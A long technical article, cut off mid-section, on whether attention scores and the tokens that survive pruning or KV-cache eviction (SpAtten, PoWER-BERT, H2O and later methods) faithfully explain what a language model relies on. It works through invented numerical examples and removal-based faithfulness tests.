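# Token pruning and attention scores as explanations of what language models rely on

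## Attention, token pruning and what makes an explanation faithful

Token pruning makes a language model run faster. While the model processes a text, a pruning rule scores each token (a word or word fragment) and drops the low-scoring ones from the rest of the computation. The score usually comes from attention, the mechanism that combines information from different places in a text. Wang, Zhang and Han (2020), in *SpAtten*, listed interpretability among the advantages of their pruning hardware, and reasoned that a token with large attention weights has a large influence on the output. If that is right, pruning also explains the model, since the remaining tokens show what the model relied on. Whether it is right depends on what attention computes, what a pruning rule removes, and what "relied on" means.

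### How a transformer processes text

Most language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary of about 37,000 in the original English–German system. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original design, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, where each position in the text takes in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each position separately.

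Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector at a position is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts a final vector into probabilities for the next token or, in a classifier, for the possible labels.

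Attention runs several times in parallel within a layer, and each parallel copy is a head. GPT-2-Small, one of the models in the SpAtten experiments, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so 144 in all. In each head, learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, multiplied with the key at another, gives a score for how well the two match. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the whole operation is:

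Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The softmax turns the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of these exponentials. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one position sum to 1.

This example follows one head at the last position, "dull", in the sentence "film was dull". Here d is 4 and the query at "dull" is (1, 1, 1, 1). All the numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the sum short.

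| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (4, 0) |
| was | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |
| dull | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 1) |

The head's output at "dull" is the weighted sum of the values: 0.09 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2) + 0.67 × (1, 1) = (1.03, 1.15). Another learned matrix converts this output back to the full width, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at "dull". In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. So "was" divides its weight between "film" and itself, and "film" gives all its weight to itself.

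Attention weights determine which positions a head takes information from, while the values and the output matrix determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. The hope that the weights might nevertheless explain a model dates back to the paper that introduced the transformer. In it, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could have the side benefit of making models more interpretable, and they included example attention maps in an appendix as support.

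### Token pruning, cache eviction and sparse attention

Three ways of saving computation have similar names but remove different things. The short sentence above can illustrate the differences. An attention link is one position attending to one position in one head. A left-to-right head has six links in "film was dull": one from "film", two from "was" and three from "dull". GPT-2-Small has 144 heads, so it has 864 links in total for these words.

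Token pruning removes a whole token. Wang and colleagues rank tokens by a cumulative attention score, the total attention weight a token has received across querying positions, heads and layers. Once a token is pruned, its query, key and value disappear from all later heads and layers, and the feed-forward parts skip it as well. *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (2021) describes the same progressive removal as the input moves up through the layers. Pruning "was" before the first layer would remove 432 of the 864 links, every link into or out of it. Real systems start pruning later because the rule needs some attention weights to rank tokens. Wang and colleagues typically left the first 15 percent of layers unpruned, and in those layers a token can already pass content to its neighbours.

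Cache eviction is used during text generation. A generating model stores the keys and values of past tokens in memory, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and *SelKV* (2026) describes eviction methods as shrinking it by permanently discarding entries. One widely cited rule, H2O, drops the token with the lowest cumulative attention but keeps a window of recent tokens. Another, TOVA, uses only the attention weights of the latest step. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes both rules. Evicting "was" after the model has processed the three words removes none of the 864 links. It stops later tokens from attending to "was", but whatever "was" contributed to the vector at "dull" stays there. Eviction can also be narrower than token pruning because, as *Cartridges* (2025) notes, a rule can drop a token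 from one head's cache and keep it in another's.

Sparse attention removes links but keeps every token. For each new query, the model selects a subset of the stored keys and leaves out the others for that step only. In *UNIQUE* (Deng, Ling and colleagues, 2026), the softmax then runs over only the selected keys, so their weights grow. If the head in the example skipped the link from "dull" to "was", the weights on "film" and "dull" would rise from 0.09 and 0.67 to 0.12 and 0.88. The model could still use "was" for the next query. According to *KVpop* (2026), a deployed frontier model uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects individual tokens with a small learned scoring module.

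The literature does not always distinguish sparse attention from eviction. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines sparse attention as computing only a subset of the query–key interactions, which makes eviction one kind of sparse attention. *KVpop* puts the two in separate categories. The distinction matters for explanation because a token that one query skips may still affect the answer through another query or another head.

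The terms "structured" and "unstructured" come from the older practice of pruning a network's learned parameters. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which can remove parameters in any pattern, from structured pruning, which removes whole sets of them, such as rows, attention heads or layers. Structured pruning gives a larger speedup on ordinary hardware. Unstructured pruning generally preserves more accuracy for each element removed, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). Token pruning is structured because it removes a token's entire row and column from every later attention matrix. Sparse attention is unstructured when the links it keeps follow no fixed pattern, but many methods fall between the two. Nawrot and colleagues list local windows, columns, diagonals and blocks of, for example, 64 by 64 tokens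 among the units that such methods keep or drop.

A person reading the result of token pruning sees a short list of words. Unstructured sparse attention instead leaves a separate set of links for each query or head, and a token may appear in some sets but not others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A list of the words that survive pruning, when offered as an explanation, is a claim about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. The judge would then act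 on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's inner process, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked has the same defect, because it measures what the model ought to have used. Better user performance with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show what it relied on. They also argue that any claim that a method is inherently interpretable needs checking, and they make no exception for attention just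 because it is part of the model.

### Two removal tests

The usual check is to remove words and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, gave the two most common versions their standard form. Let x be the full text, r the top-ranked tokens, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y, the label it predicted from the full text. Then:

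comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "a dull film" a 0.90 probability of being a negative review, and the explanation ranks "dull" first. Without "dull" the probability falls to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. With "dull" alone it is 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.04. Both results favour the explanation: a faithful ranking should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after losing its supposed reasons. (Some later papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.)

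A ranking has no natural cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over several, taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Their results on film reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful, even when the classifier is accurate (its F1 score was 0.97). They compared attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the human annotators, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Attention still beat the random ranking, which scored 0.058, so it carried some information about what the classifier used.

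Removal tests use texts with missing tokens, which may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's reaction to them may reveal little about how it handled the intact text. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore proposed soft erasure, which randomly blanks out parts of every token's vector in proportion to the token's importance score instead of deleting whole tokens. They then checked how often each test scored a real explanation higher than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 53 percent of cases and the ordinary version in 39 percent, so the soft test is better but still imprecise.

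Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft tests are also biased toward methods with larger average scores, because these methods leave a different amount of text intact. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention scores kept 17. Their corrected version makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. They also distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention after the erasure and freezing the original attention weights. With recomputation, the measured change includes the effect of redistributed attention as well as the loss of the token's content.

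### Needed, enough, or looked at

The two removal tests correspond to two meanings of "the model relied on this token". Comprehensiveness tests whether the token was necessary for the prediction, and sufficiency tests whether it was enough. Attention weights instead record that a head attended to the token. The invented figures below, all probabilities of a negative label, show how these can differ.

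| Text | Token | Full text | Token removed | Token alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dull, tedious film | dull | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| not a good film | not | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| a dull film. | the full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

In the first text, "dull" is nearly enough for the verdict but hardly needed, because "tedious" carries the same information. Such duplication complicates every deletion experiment. In the second text, "not" is needed but decides little on its own. The full stop is neither needed nor enough, yet the attention formula allows a head to give it most of its weight. These cases break an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in heat-maps, which give each word one score and treat the contributions of different words as independent.

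A cumulative attention score measures how much attention a token receives from the heads. The claim that the tokens kept after pruning reveal what the model relied on means that this score also predicts a token's deletion effect, the change in the output when someone removes, masks or overwrites it. Pruning tests this claim only in part, because it keeps the top-ranked tokens and drops the rest, much as the sufficiency test does, but never removes the top-ranked tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some inputs. They suggest establishing how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs, rather than seeking a yes-or-no answer.

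## Examples as evidence: the tokens that survive pruning in SpAtten

Wang and colleagues support their interpretability claim with a few example sentences and the words that survived pruning in each. The strength of this evidence depends on how SpAtten's pruning rule selects words and on what else could explain why these words survived.

### How the rule scores and removes tokens

The rule keeps a running score for each token, starting at zero. Let A_h[i, j] be the attention weight that position i gives to position j in head h. Once a layer has computed its attention weights, the algorithm takes three steps:

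1. It adds to each token's score all the attention weight that the token received in this layer: s_j ← s_j + Σ_h Σ_i A_h[i, j].
2. It ranks the n tokens still present by score and keeps the top k = n × (1 − p), where p is the pruning ratio for the layer.
3. It passes only those k tokens on to the next layer, along with their scores. The others never return.

The table below gives a worked example for "not a good film" with one head and two layers. Like BERT, the model is a transformer for tasks such as classification, and every position can attend to every other. All the weights are invented. The first four rows show how each position divides its attention in the first layer.

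| | to "not" | to "a" | to "good" | to "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from "not" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| from "a" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| from "good" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| from "film" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score after layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Received in layer 2 | pruned | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Score after layer 2 | pruned | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

A pruning ratio of one quarter removes "not" after the first layer and leaves three tokens. A ratio of one third then removes "a" after the second layer, which leaves "good film". "Not" cannot return, even if the second layer of the unpruned model would have given it most of the attention. The model may still classify the review as negative, because "good" gave 0.2 of its attention to "not" in the first layer and so took in some of that word's content. But a person who saw only "good film" would probably guess that the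 review was positive.

In GPT-2, which generates text, the score also accumulates over generation steps, because each new token adds a set of attention weights in every head. Wang and colleagues justify this with the intuition that a token unimportant for one generated word should be unimportant for the others too.

Engineers choose the pruning ratio in advance. Wang and colleagues prune more from longer texts, which contain more redundancy. They report that they can remove over 70 percent of the tokens from GPT-2 inputs of about 1,000 tokens, but less than 15 percent from 12-token sentences in CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The number of surviving words therefore reflects a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and does not show how many words the model used.

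### Why a large weight should mean a large influence

Wang and colleagues give a short argument for the score. A head's output is its attention weights multiplied by the value vectors, so a token with a larger weight has more influence on the output. They then connect each value vector to a word. In the first layer, the values come directly from the input tokens. In later layers, each position also holds information from other positions, but they consider the values still largely determined by the input tokens, because each token's starting vector remains part of the residual stream. They add that summing over several heads and layers makes the score more reliable.

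Both steps are matters of degree, and the paper measures neither. It does not report how much of a later value vector still comes from the token at that position. The token score also leaves out the values, although they are one of the two factors in the product that the argument starts from. It has no measure of size comparable to the one the same algorithm uses to prune heads, which adds up the absolute values of each head's output on the grounds that a head with larger outputs has more influence on the layer's result.

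### The examples

The first example is a film review that begins "A wonderful movie". The reviewer assures viewers that they will remember it, admire its conception and resolve some of their confusions. In the slides from their conference talk, Wang and colleagues show five surviving words: "sure", "remember", "admire", "resolve" and "confusions". They write in their paper that these words make it easy to interpret why BERT classifies the review as positive.

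The reading is natural, but the rule pruned "wonderful", the plainest praise in the review. The model may have made little use of the word, or the word's content may have passed into other vectors before it was pruned, as with "not" in the worked example. Deleting "wonderful" from the review and rerunning the model would help distinguish these cases, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

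In the second example, BERT rates the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Pruning removes words such as "your" and "is" and keeps "upset" and "bothering". A person comparing the sentences would probably pick out the same two words, so they are a plausible explanation of the rating. This doesn't show that the rating depended on them. Replacing "bothering" with an unrelated verb could test that.

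The third example comes from GPT-2. The text introduces Du Fu as a poet of the Tang dynasty and ends with efforts "to translate the work of Du Fu into", after which the model generates "English". Only "Du", "translate" and "into" survive pruning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may identify the name as untypical of English and infer that the translation must be into English. However, "translate" and "into" already make the name of a language likely, and English is a likely guess in an English text, so "Du" may have contributed nothing. It could also have survived because of its position. The slide lists "Du" before "translate", which suggests that the surviving "Du" is the first word of the text. In a left-to-right model, every later position can attend to the first word and so raise its score. Replacing the name with a typically English one would test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

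Wang and colleagues also plot the cumulative scores in GPT-2 layer by layer, for a text in which the model generates the word "papers". This word attends heavily to "published" and "many" nearby, and to "researcher" and "architecture" further away. They note that the important tokens, such as "published", are consistent across layers. Some of that consistency arises because each cumulative score includes the scores from all earlier layers, so a token with a large early lead will usually keep it even if later layers attend to something else.

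Another picture in the slides shows "As a visual treat, the film is almost perfect" pruned from 11 tokens to 5 and then to 2, "film" and "perfect". The picture has eight heads in the first layer, whereas the BERT models in the paper have 12 or 16, so it is at least partly schematic.

### What the examples can support

Wang and colleagues conclude from these pictures that token pruning "shows which tokens are attended most by the model", and they rate it as more interpretable than two rival accelerators. The statement about attention is true almost by construction, because the pruning rule ranks tokens by the attention they receive. The stronger claim that the surviving words drove the output needs evidence from outside the attention score.

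The examples in the SpAtten paper provide little evidence of what the model relies on. The paper covers 30 benchmarks but shows the surviving words for only a few sentences, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose those sentences or say how often the surviving words make no sense. Each picture comes with a human interpretation, the kind of support that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. Wang and colleagues also cite the pruned words, such as "it", "are", "to" and "is", as a sign that the score is effective, but filtering out a fixed list of common words could remove the same ones without running the model.

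After adding token pruning, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for two hours on average to recover accuracy. During fine-tuning, a model can learn to do its task with the tokens that the rule leaves. The surviving tokens may therefore matter to the fine-tuned model in a way they never did to the original, so they are poor evidence of what a model without this training relies on.

### An earlier system with a removal test

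Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, used a similar score and did test it by removing words. Their system also prunes tokens from BERT, but it considers one layer at a time. A word's significance is the attention it receives in the current layer, added over querying positions and heads:

Sig(w) = Σ_h Σ_w′ A_h[w′, w]

The main difference from SpAtten's token score is that nothing carries over from earlier layers. The system learns during training how many tokens to keep at each layer. On one dataset with inputs of 256 tokens, it learned to keep 153 after the first layer and 5 after the last. It never removes the special token that BERT uses for its final prediction.

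To check the score, Goyal and colleagues used a BERT model that had been trained to classify film reviews but not modified or retrained for pruning. They removed a single word at one layer and compared the resulting labels with the original ones, then repeated this for words of every rank and at every layer. They measured agreement by mutual information, which had a maximum of about 0.69 here. Agreement was lower when they removed high-scoring words and rose as they removed lower-ranked ones. On average, then, the attention score carried information about how deleting a word affected the model's labels.

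The test has two weaknesses as evidence about explanations. First, it averages over a whole dataset, so it does not show that the ranking within any one review is right. Second, many of the low-ranked "words" were probably padding, the blank tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length. Goyal and colleagues padded the reviews to 128 positions for this test, but used a length of 64 for the same dataset in their main experiments. Removing padding should barely affect the model's output, so its presence would make the ranking look better than it is for real words.

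Goyal and colleagues also give example sentences, but with a warning that SpAtten omits. Each sentence has 12 tokens, and their system keeps 7 after the first layer and only 2 at the end. It removes stop words and punctuation first. They acknowledge that later layers may seem to eliminate more relevant words, and explain that the surviving tokens have already absorbed those words' information. They call this process diffusion and measured it in two ways. The vectors at different positions grew more similar from layer to layer, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 percent on average, from 92.43 percent, when they read the final prediction from other positions instead of the special token. If nearly any position can supply the answer by the last layer, the identity of the last two survivors reveals little about which words the model needed. SpAtten prunes the same kind of model, so diffusion may also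 explain the missing "wonderful".

### Sensible-looking attention can be unfaithful

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured human approval and faithfulness separately. Their model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. As in a transformer head, the attention layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors. The model judged the sentiment of one thing in a sentence toward another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the speaker's sentiment toward the collaborator is positive. They trained one version's attention weights to match the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label.

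To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn, recorded the drop in the model's confidence, and treated the word with the largest drop as the most influential. They then went down the attention ranking from the largest weight and counted how many inspections, which they called probes, it took to find that word. They also added up the attention weight on the words ranked above it, which would average 0.5 for a random ranking.

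On MPQA, a collection of sentences with marked opinions, crowd workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time. Yet that attention systematically favored other words over the one that mattered most to the model. Going down the attention ranking, it took an average of 16.98 probes to reach that word, more than in a random order, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the attention weight, also worse than random.

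The training had pushed the weights toward words that people choose, so high approval is no surprise. But the crowd workers also accepted the untrained attention 87.9 percent of the time. They saw only sentences that both versions had classified correctly and with some confidence, much like the examples in a paper. Approval of such a picture is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

The two qualities do not always diverge. On GFBF, a second collection, which covers whether one thing is good or bad for another, the trained attention needed about 2 probes, down from more than 8 before the training. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference between the collections comes from the marked reasons, which averaged fewer than two words in GFBF but more than four in MPQA, where they often included words the model did not need. The study examined only the single most influential word,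 in a network simpler than a transformer, so its figures do not apply to SpAtten.

### From SpAtten to large language models

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar score to large language models, using it to decide what to evict from the cache. In October 2023, Wang and colleagues released a version of SpAtten for large language models, along with a chatbot based on Llama, a family of openly available models.

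Zhang and colleagues first examined attention in unmodified models. In almost all layers of the OPT model, over 95 percent of the attention weights were below one percent of the largest weight from the same position. When they added up the attention that each token received, a few tokens accounted for most of the total. They named these tokens heavy hitters and designed a rule to keep them in memory while the model generates text.

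Each head can store the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens. Half of the slots go to the most recent tokens, because recent words tend to be closely related to the current one. The other half go to heavy hitters, the tokens with the highest running totals of attention. When a new token arrives, the head computes its attention weights over the stored tokens and adds them to those totals. If the cache is then over its limit, the head evicts the token with the lowest total among those outside the recent window.

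Suppose the budget is four and the model has just processed "the plot drags and bores". The head keeps "and" and "bores" because they are recent. Suppose the running totals for the others are 2.9 for "the", 0.6 for "plot" and 1.1 for "drags" (invented figures). The head evicts "plot" and keeps "the". Much of that 2.9 has nothing to do with meaning. As the first token, "the" could attend only to itself, so its total started at 1, and four later words could then add to it.

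Zhang and colleagues noticed this bias toward older tokens and tried ranking by average attention instead of the total, but performance fell. They also found many heavy hitters at the beginnings of sentences, which they took to suggest that initial tokens play a substantial role in later output. A score that mixes a token's importance with its age can still be useful for managing a cache.

They also prove that the rule's choice of tokens is close to the best possible, assuming that attention is submodular, meaning that an extra token adds less when the cache already holds more. The proof scores the stored set by the attention it receives, and does not bound the change in the model's output.

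The three rules differ in what they add up and what they remove:

| | Attention added over | Same tokens for every head? | What the rule removes | How many tokens stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoWER-BERT (Goyal and colleagues) | positions and heads in one layer | yes | the whole token | a number learned for each layer |
| SpAtten (Wang and colleagues) | positions, heads, layers so far and generation steps | yes | the whole token | a preset ratio, lower for longer texts |
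| H2O (Zhang and colleagues) | positions so far, in one head | no | the stored key and value in that head | a preset budget, half for recent tokens |

H2O chooses which tokens to keep separately for each head and layer. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over SpAtten, because a token can matter in one head and not in another. But it makes the surviving tokens harder to use as an explanation, because H2O has no step that combines the heads' separate lists into one.

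H2O avoids one of the problems with SpAtten's examples because it works on pretrained models without further training. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped drastically when they masked the heavy hitters, so these tokens matter as a group. The experiment does not show which of them the model needed for a particular answer, or whether a token with twice the attention has a larger deletion effect. Both questions require measuring the effect of deleting individual tokens. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) later used such deletion effects to train a predictor that takes as input the attention each token receives in each head, and reached a correlation of 0.88.

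## The algebra of one attention layer: why a large weight can have a small effect

For one head at one position, the attention formula gives the exact effect of deleting a token. This effect depends on the token's value vector as well as its attention weight, so the token with the largest weight can have the smallest effect.

### Removing one token from one head

Let p_i be the attention weight that the head gives to token i, let v_i be that token's value vector, and let a be the head's output, so that a = Σ p_i v_i. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, a paper on cache eviction, derive the effect of removing token j in three steps:

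1. Without token j, the sum of exponentials in the softmax falls from Z to Z(1 − p_j), while the other exponentials stay the same.
2. Each remaining weight therefore grows from p_i to p_i/(1 − p_j), and the weights again sum to 1.
3. The new output is (a − p_j v_j)/(1 − p_j). Subtracting the old output a gives the change:

change = p_j/(1 − p_j) · (a − v_j)

*CAOTE* (2025) had already used the length of this vector to score tokens for eviction. The vector's first factor grows with the attention weight. The second is the difference between the head's output and the token's value. If the output and the value are equal, removing the token doesn't change the head's output, however large the token's weight.

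The invented example below uses single numbers instead of vectors as values. With all three tokens present, the output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.4.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Output without the token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 3.00 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 3.43 | +1.03 |
| C | 0.1 | 12 | 1.33 | −1.07 |

Removing A leaves B and C with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes 3.00. A has six times the weight of C but a little over half its effect. Ranking the tokens by how much their removal changes the output reverses the ranking by attention.

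The formula can also be written as p_j · (m − v_j), where m is the output that the other tokens would produce without token j. For A, m is 3, so the change is 0.6 × (3 − 2). A token affects the head only to the extent that its value differs from m. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, also conclude that a token needs both a non-negligible weight and a value that differs from the current output to have an effect. The weight still matters a lot, and if every token's value differed from the output of the others by the same amount, ranking tokens by weight would be correct.

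The head's output then passes through the output matrix, which can stretch some changes and shrink others, so Go and Park measure the change after this step. In many current models, several heads share each stored key and value, so evicting a token affects all of them. Their changes can partly cancel, so the sum of the heads' separate scores is an upper limit on the total change.

This algebra covers only the step from a head's weights to its output in a single layer. Deleting a word from the text would also change the vectors at other positions, and later layers can amplify or cancel the difference. But the argument for SpAtten's score starts from this step, and even here a larger weight does not guarantee a larger influence.

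### Multiplying the weight by the size of the value

How often the weights mislead depends on how much the values vary in a real model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in BERT. They first combined the value and output matrices into one transformation f, so that a head's contribution to position i becomes a plain sum over the tokens it attends to:

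y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

Here x_j is the vector at position j and α_ij is the attention weight from i to j. Token j adds the vector α_ij f(x_j). The norm-based analysis uses the length of this vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight alone.

They ran a BERT model with 144 heads on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT adds a classification token at the start of each input and a separator token after each paragraph. These tokens, periods and commas received very large attention weights, as earlier studies had found. Their contributions were generally small, because the heads that attended to them most gave them short vectors. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. This supports an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. It also fits an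 earlier finding that changing the attention weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words.

For ordinary words the same correlation was only −0.06, so their vector lengths neither cancelled nor reinforced the weights. Within a head, the length typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. That spread can change which of two words has the larger effect if their weights are similar, but not if their weights differ tenfold. In BERT, the weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation.

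Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's place in the frequency list and its vector length was 0.75, against 0.06 for its attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mostly through the values, which SpAtten's score leaves out.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that norms matched German words to their English translations more cleanly than weights did in a translation model. They judged the matches against human annotations, so this test cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

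The norm-based score, weight times the size of the value, also fails to measure the effect of removing a token. In the example above, the score is 1.2 for A, 0 for B and 1.2 for C, yet removing B changes the output by 1.03. B adds nothing to the output itself, but it holds 0.3 of the attention, and removing it shifts that share to tokens whose values are not zero. The score equals the size of the change only if the other attention weights stay fixed after the removal, which is one of the two conditions that Huang and Chan distinguish.

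### Pruning scores that include the values

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, applied a similar product to cache eviction in large language models. They multiply the attention a token has received by the size of its value vector:

I_k = S_k · ‖v_k‖₁

Size here means the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The attention term S_k can be H2O's running total or a sum over recent positions only, as in the eviction rule Scissorhands. Both versions were tested on two models of 7 billion parameters with LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as question answering, summarization and code completion. With half of the cache kept, adding the value term to H2O improved results on 12 of the 16 tasks for each model. Adding it to Scissorhands improved results on 13 tasks for one model and 14 for the other.

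Most of these gains were small. When Guo and colleagues added the value term to H2O on Llama 2, 13 of the 16 scores moved by less than one point and the average rose by about 0.4. They also had to exempt the first few tokens of a text from eviction. These tokens often have very large weights but values close to zero, so the product ranks them near the bottom. Yet evicting them shifts attention to all the other tokens and harms the output, as removing B did in the example. Go and Park's removal score needs no such exemption because it already includes the shift.

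Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LongFlow*, show how the product relates to the exact formula. If the softmax denominator stayed the same after an eviction, the output would change by just p_j v_j, whose length is the weight times the length of the value vector. They prove that the error of this shortcut is at most 2V p_j/(1 − p_j), where V is the length of the longest value vector. This bound is about 0.02V for a weight of 0.01 but 3V for a weight of 0.6. Su and colleagues consider the shortcut justified because their method evicts tokens with low weights. However, the score, which is the length of p_j v_j, is at most p_j V, so it shrinks along with the bound when the weight is low. The bound therefore keeps the absolute error small but does not ensure that low-weight tokens are ranked correctly.

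In *KVCompose* (2025), multiplying attention by the length of the value vector did not reliably improve eviction. These lengths varied by a factor of up to about 100, far more than in Kobayashi and colleagues' BERT, so including them should have made a difference. Results improved modestly for Qwen models in some settings but got clearly worse for Llama-3.1-8B, and the method went back to using attention alone.

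### Removing many tokens at once

Pruning removes many tokens, and their combined effect is not the sum of their single effects. In the example, removing B and C together leaves only A and changes the output from 2.4 to 2. This change of 0.4 is smaller than the effect of removing either token alone, because B pulled the output down and C pulled it up. Removing the two tokens with the smallest single effects, A and B, would leave C and move the output to 12. Removing the two with the least attention would drop B and C, which is the best pair, even though the attention ranking was exactly wrong for single removals.

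Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the general formula. If J is the set of removed tokens and P_J their total attention weight, then:

change = Σ_{j in J} p_j (a − v_j) / (1 − P_J)

Finding the set of tokens of a given size whose removal causes the smallest change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. DropKV instead scores each token separately, as if it were the only one removed. It squares the size of the change that removing the token would cause, adds the results over the last eight positions of the prompt, and evicts the tokens with the lowest totals.

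They prove that this shortcut comes within a constant factor of the best set under two conditions. The candidates for eviction must have small attention weights, and the differences a − v_j must all lie within a cone around one direction, so that they cannot cancel. The example violates both conditions, but they held together for 89 percent of the combinations of layer, head and position in a Llama model, 88 percent in a Mistral model and 73 percent in a Qwen model. The guarantee is loose, with a median factor of 10 to 12. The shortcut did much better than that when Zhang, Gurses and colleagues searched small sets exhaustively, with a median change at most 1.16 times the smallest possible. Separate scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which low-weight tokens a head can lose, but the proof does not cover heavily weighted tokens, which are the ones an explanation would highlight.

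SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt and ignores the values. DropKV outscored it on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks, with texts of 128,000 tokens and 5 percent of the cache kept. The scores were 82.0 against 79.6 on Llama, 83.8 against 76.7 on Qwen and 85.4 against 77.7 on Mistral. Much of the gain came from a few tasks in which the model has to find a planted item. On a task that asks for the most frequent words, DropKV did slightly worse than SnapKV on Llama. The competing methods mostly ran with the default settings from their own papers, so using the values may not account for the whole difference.

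### When value information helps

In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the values by replacing SnapKV's score and keeping its attention data, budget and selection procedure. The new score applies the removal formula to blocks of neighbouring tokens, using each block's total attention and average value. They made 96 comparisons, covering sixteen LongBench tasks with three models and two cache sizes.

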